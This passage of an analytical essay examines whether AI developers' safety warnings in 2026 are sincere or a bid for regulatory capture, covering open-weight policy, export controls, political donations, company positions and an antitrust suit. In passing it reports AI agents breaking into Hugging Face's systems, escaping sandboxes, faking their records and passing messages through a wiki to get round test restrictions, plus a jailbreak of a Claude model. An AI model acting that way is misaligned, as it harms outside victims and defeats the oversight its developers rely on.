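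Open models may simply have been less able to do serious damage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that open models trail frontier models by a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. If the gap is six months, then by January 2027 anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as OpenAI's July agents, and some people would run it with no monitoring. If researchers later found a dangerous tendency in that model, they could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

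Defenders could use those six months to repair their systems with the stronger closed models, but only if the models don't refuse their requests. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Nvidia argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines lose time "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

This is strong evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that the model must be open, because the developer of a closed model could approve trusted defenders in advance. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, by Bloomberg's editors in Advisor Perspectives, recommends making the best models widely available for defensive work while tightly controlling features such as unsupervised internet access. But under such a scheme, Hugging Face might have needed OpenAI's permission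 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, which it would not need with an open-weight model.

Amodei's best counterexample is biological. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Software companies can often fix a flaw much faster. The signatories' comparison with open-source software may therefore hold for hacking but not for pandemics. However, none of the known incidents resembles a biological attack, and the scenario involves a person who intends harm rather than a rogue agent.

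Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models are riskier. Testers would need to remove an open model's safeguards first, since some users will. Even then, as Toner pointed out after the July intrusion, accidents can happen inside the developer's laboratory before a pre-release test takes place. The intrusion is a better argument for inspecting laboratories than for restricting which models people can download.

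### Where the policy stood by December 2026

The administration moved away from its harshest options after an outcry from technology companies. In early August it settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly leaves released open models alone, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Anthropic and OpenAI would want the opposite from a captured government.

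Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Moonshot, Alibaba and others, including modified versions. If these proposals became law, an American start-up that built its product on Kimi could lose government customers without breaking any rule.

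Meanwhile, Anthropic tried to counter distillation by making Claude's reasoning harder for users to extract, limiting or banning suspicious accounts, and charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. The company said in October that these measures had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but had also reduced revenue and caused some disruption to legitimate customers. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

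The government acted on chips instead. In May, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), had reminded American exporters that they already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But Chinese developers could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this too, by requiring licences. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

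Chinese models remained generally legal for American businesses, but two of Amodei's three measures had advanced. The government had tightened the chip controls, and American companies had made distillation harder. Compulsory testing, the measure that would also have bound Anthropic, had not become federal law.

Masnick's prediction was partly right, because these steps are slowing the developers of the best open-weight models. But the steps apply to those developers because they are Chinese, and would slow a closed Chinese model just as much. American open-weight developers can still buy the chips. One of them, the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection AI, released its first model in October and may benefit from weaker Chinese competition as much as Anthropic does.

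## Whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings

Only Congress could make such testing compulsory nationwide, and in 2026 people with a stake in AI spent heavily to influence who was elected to it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November elections. Much of it went to super PACs, campaign groups that may accept donations of any size as long as they act independently of candidates.

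The donors wanted different things, and so did the companies they came from. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each taken a different position on regulation, and their records don't support the claim that the industry has a single motive.

### Two networks of political money

Two rival networks did most of the spending:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal law that blocks state ones |
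| Best-known donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Published figures for donations to Leading the Future differ. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) draws on federal filings and puts the total from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports $25 million from the Brockmans and a combined $50 million from the firm and its founders, for a total of $75 million. The higher total would be right if Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million on top of $50 million from their firm. On either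 count, the venture capitalists gave at least twice as much as the Brockmans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for and against him, slightly less than Stan does. That was 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

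The election results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules, because many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas whom it called a "MAGA warrior". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

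The capture explanation predicts that people at the leading companies will fund politicians who want strict rules. Anthropic's donations fit that prediction, but Brockman's do not. If Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted regulation to shut out start-ups, he would be unlikely to finance a campaign against one of the legislators who wrote it. His donations fit corrosive capture better, since they support Leading the Future, which works to keep rules light.

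### OpenAI

In 2023 Altman asked Congress to license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. It welcomed the RAISE Act after New York's governor signed it, and in 2026 it supported the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits.

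A company can sensibly prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But there was no national law, so OpenAI's preference would have left it with fewer obligations until Congress acted. Its support for the Illinois law is therefore better evidence that its warnings are sincere than its many calls for a federal framework.

Brockman's donation to Leading the Future made OpenAI's position look worse. The group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and Rozen reports that it tried to influence at least 48 congressional races. Brockman donated personally, not for the company, and has said that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". OpenAI said in June that no outside political group represented its views.

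Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, but they never did. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes a message Brockman sent to OpenAI staff in June, in which he felt "terrible" that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Because he wrote this for colleagues, it is better evidence of his reasons than a press statement would be. He mentioned the trouble the group was causing at OpenAI but no change of mind about regulation. The message predates the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it.

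Some OpenAI employees had criticised their president's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That is under 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave, but these employees were offering money to support rules that could slow their own employer.

After the July attack, OpenAI paused training and shut down the research model responsible for most of it. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again and that the company was pausing training a second time. A pause slows a developer while its rivals keep working. The loss may be modest, though, because a company can use some of the idle chips to serve customers, and OpenAI had never planned to sell the research model. The second pause also means that OpenAI had resumed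 training within about two months, before it could reliably contain its agents.

OpenAI took a bigger risk by letting in outside investigators. Newton points out that the company did this voluntarily, and the METR report made OpenAI look worse by revealing a much larger attack and agents that faked their records. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential material. By then Hugging Face had published its own findings and lawmakers were asking questions, so refusing would also have hurt the company.

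OpenAI has said much less about its own safety framework. It appears not to have said publicly whether the July models were good enough at finding and exploiting unknown flaws to trigger its promise to halt development. It could argue that they weren't, because the agents got into Hugging Face with passwords users had accidentally exposed. But the agents had also found unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

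The training pause doesn't show whether OpenAI's conduct matches its warnings. If OpenAI paused because its framework required it to, the framework worked and the company should say so. If it paused for other reasons, outsiders still don't know what would make the framework require a pause. A public promise is a credible signal only if people can tell when the company has broken it.

### Anthropic

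Anthropic has supported state regulation more consistently. It asked legislators to change SB 1047, including by removing a provision that would have let the state sue before harm occurred. After they made some of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad, but the company welcomed the final law.

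Anthropic's changes made SB 1047 easier on all large developers, including Anthropic. That is an odd thing to do if the aim is to raise rivals' costs, but an industry that wanted a weaker law would do the same.

Anthropic has also given at least $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The restriction may achieve little, because a non-profit that receives money for lobbying can then spend its own lobbying budget on elections. According to Koltai, Public First Action gave about $24 million to its three super PACs. The group doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of that $24 million Anthropic's gifts freed up.

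Forty million dollars is also a small sacrifice for a company worth nearly $1 trillion, about 0.004 percent of its value. What the money supports is more useful evidence. Public First opposes federal laws that would block state AI rules, and Amodei has called such laws "too blunt". The state laws Public First wants to protect place their heavier duties on Anthropic and exempt start-ups.

The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October fits badly with this, because one clause would have overridden some state laws. A company could consistently oppose a ban on state rules by itself and accept one paired with a strong federal law, but safety advocates doubted that this draft was strong enough. A company's private requests are usually better evidence of what it wants than its public statements, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause only after the bill leaked.

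Anthropic also kept building stronger models while it warned about them. It released Claude Mythos 5 in June. On 9 September it admitted that Mythos 5 had been reckless in tests, and by then it was already reporting results for Claude Mythos 5.1. Amodei published his call for a joint slowdown three days later. Anthropic could reply that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, but any company in the race could make the same argument.

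### The order that took Anthropic's models away

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government used export controls, which can cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as well as sending it abroad. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality that evening.

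The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method found a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that the order followed the discovery of ways around the safeguards.

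The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls and that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government may have feared the models, wanted to punish the company, or both.

In June a government order took two of Anthropic's best products off the market and left its competitors' models on sale, the opposite of what a company seeking regulatory capture would want. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings led to the order. Still, a company that tells officials its models could be dangerous gives them a reason to restrict those models, and it can't choose which of their powers they use.

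Before June, Anthropic's executives might have assumed that warning of danger would lead only to rules they could accept, but after that month they knew it could lead to harsher ones. Amodei's call in late July for compulsory tests, including tests of Anthropic's own models, is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than the same call would have been a year earlier. It isn't conclusive, because a law with fixed procedures could also protect Anthropic from another sudden order.

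Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. Six weeks after the Fable 5 order, Anthropic was the only major AI developer that had not signed the letter defending open weights, although Constantin thinks it had made much the same argument for itself in June. The criticism has some force, because Anthropic had objected when officials withdrew its model over abilities that other public models shared. But Anthropic could consistently object to an unexplained order and want a rule that tests every model the same way.

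### Who would have found out anyway

Both companies have confessed to serious failures. A confession is better evidence of candour if the company could have kept quiet:

| Incident | How long before the public learned | Would it have come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI came forward within about two days of tracing it | Very likely, because the victim had gone public and called the police |
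| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | About two months after the last edits | It did, because volunteers found the evidence |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | About a week after it began searching | Probably not soon, since the victims it had reached had noticed nothing |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Up to five weeks after it found the records | Quite possibly, because METR was about to review its files |
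| Claude's false murder tip | Almost twelve weeks after the event | Probably not, because the tip had gone to the police's spam folder |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI in this comparison. Its July disclosure is the best example of a company volunteering damaging facts that outsiders were unlikely to discover. But Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's admission, when every large developer could expect to be asked whether its agents had done the same. Claude's attempts to break into outside systems had gone unreported since January.

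OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack soon after it worked out what had happened, but its silence about the wiki counts against it. The agents had used the wiki to get round restrictions during a test, and knowing about it would have helped outsiders understand an attack in which agents traded messages in much the same way. Harmless edits to an obscure website may, however, have seemed too minor to announce.

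Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company doing so to disclose risks that would matter to a buyer. If a break-in came to light after the sale, shareholders could sue. The companies may therefore have been open partly out of legal caution, whether or not anyone there feared their models.

Anthropic first described its July cases as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. If executives were using incidents to promote a bill, we would expect them to announce their cases near the vote and describe them as dramatically as possible. Anthropic took a harsher view only after further tests, in the same month it started promoting a slowdown. The timing of the second account fits regulatory capture better than that of the first, but the tests gave Anthropic a reason to change its mind.

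### Google and Meta

Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. Since then, Google has mostly backed positions that others put forward. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown the day it appeared, and his co-founder Shane Legg signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter about slowing AI development. Google also signed the letter defending open weights, a few days late. It is not among the main donors to either super PAC network.

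Google has therefore given up very little by issuing its warnings, and we can learn very little about its motives from them. It confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems but released few details. A company that says less than Anthropic is accused of fearmongering less often, but it also gives outsiders less evidence to check.

Meta has behaved most like an ordinary company facing regulation. It argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing open models, and in 2025 it set up its own super PACs for state elections, including one for California. It was also among the first to sign the open-weights letter. But Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI laboratory, joined Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly 1,400 technology workers had signed that letter by the time Newton wrote about it.

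That letter is hard to explain as one company's lobbying strategy, because it had support from senior people at companies that disagree about open models and state laws. It could still serve the companies' shared interests, since they might all welcome a break from an expensive race.

### The slowdown and the lawsuit

The companies' shared interest in slowing down soon became a legal problem, because competitors in the United States generally may not agree to limit what they produce. Each company may slow down on its own, and they may jointly ask the government for a law. But a private agreement to slow down together could be illegal even if everyone involved has good intentions.

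In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Hassabis also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money.

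The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all may lobby for regulation or an exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their objection to a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The plaintiffs trace the plan to the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

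The subscribers who are suing will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives publicly praising the same idea on the same day is some evidence of this, but companies often make similar statements without a deal. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that customers lost something as a result. OpenAI's second training pause doesn't prove this, because OpenAI said it paused in response to its own agents' escape.

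It took only six days for someone to sue, so the legal risk Amodei described was real. That is some evidence against Sacks's view that the companies wanted an exemption so they could form a cartel, and against Hanley and Rao's claim that the request was a ruse. An exemption could still let companies limit competition, whatever their reasons, if it allowed them to agree on how much computing each may use for training. One that covered only the exchange of safety findings would be hard to use for raising prices.

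The wording Amodei proposed is closer to the first kind of waiver, but the slowdown he wants would probably need the second, so critics have a fair reason to ask for the exact terms. The mismatch doesn't show bad faith, since he made the request in public and wanted the government involved.

### The White House accord

At the end of September, six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. According to Rozen, they promised to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their AI systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Brockman signed for OpenAI while the super PAC he had helped fund was campaigning for candidates who oppose heavier regulation. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they could see where public opinion was.

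The companies gave up little by signing the accord, because it is voluntary and their main rivals accepted the same promises. The promise about hacking addresses a real gap, since ordinary hacking laws are hard to apply when no person intended the break-in. But even before the accord, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to attack outside companies, so a promise alone may change nothing.

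The choice of auditors will be more informative about whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings. A company would take a real risk by letting an auditor inspect its internal tests and publish unwelcome findings, whereas an auditor who only checks paperwork would give it publicity with little risk.

### What the critics gain

The people who call the warnings a bid for capture would also gain or lose from the result:

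| Critic or opponent of restrictions | What it gains if lawmakers dismiss the warnings | What complicates a purely commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More orders for chips and less pressure to stop selling them to China | The open-weights letter it organised conceded that developers lose control of released weights |
| Meta | Freedom to publish powerful models without outside approval | It disclosed a break-in by its own model |
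| Venture investors | Cheaper models for the start-ups they own, and fewer delays before those companies can be sold | Some also own shares in the companies they criticise |
| Open-model companies | More users, customers and influence | Hugging Face defended safeguards on closed models after the attack |

Nvidia has more at stake than any start-up. Campaign Legal Center notes that Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by making the chips that AI needs. A slowdown could mean fewer large training runs and so fewer chip orders. Amodei's proposed chip controls would also cost Nvidia sales in China.

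Andreessen Horowitz's motives are harder to infer because the firm has invested in OpenAI. Rules that entrenched OpenAI would make that investment more valuable, yet the firm and its founders are the largest donors to the network fighting such rules. They may expect regulation to hurt OpenAI too, or have more to gain from the many other companies they have invested in. They may also believe what Andreessen wrote in 2023, that licensing would create a cartel.

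Joe Lonsdale's criticism looked unusually disinterested because he owns shares in Anthropic. But he was also an early backer of Leading the Future. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes the group as aiming to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. When Lonsdale complained in September about wealthy people funding groups to influence AI rules, he had already funded one himself. His Anthropic shares are still some evidence that his criticism is disinterested, but much weaker evidence than they first seemed.

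Some investors have also dismissed talk of a slowdown as regulatory capture while predicting serious harm from AI. Newton quotes one such forecast, of "grid outages, utility outages, transportation chaos, bioweapons, uncontrolled cyber swarms and the like". People who expect such harm may reasonably think a slowdown is the wrong remedy, but they can't also claim that the danger is only a marketing story.

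Few of the critics have made significant sacrifices, so by the test that makes us cautious about Anthropic, we should be at least as cautious about them. Hugging Face is a partial exception because it passed up an easy chance to attack the safeguards on its rivals' closed models.

In June, the government had just shut down Anthropic's best models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute condemned the order, even though both favour light regulation and disagree with Anthropic's strategy. They wrote that it was "nothing to celebrate", even for people who disagreed with the company, and that unexplained controls would make every developer slower to release new models. Their defence of Anthropic suggests that they were not motivated only by a wish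 to see it lose.
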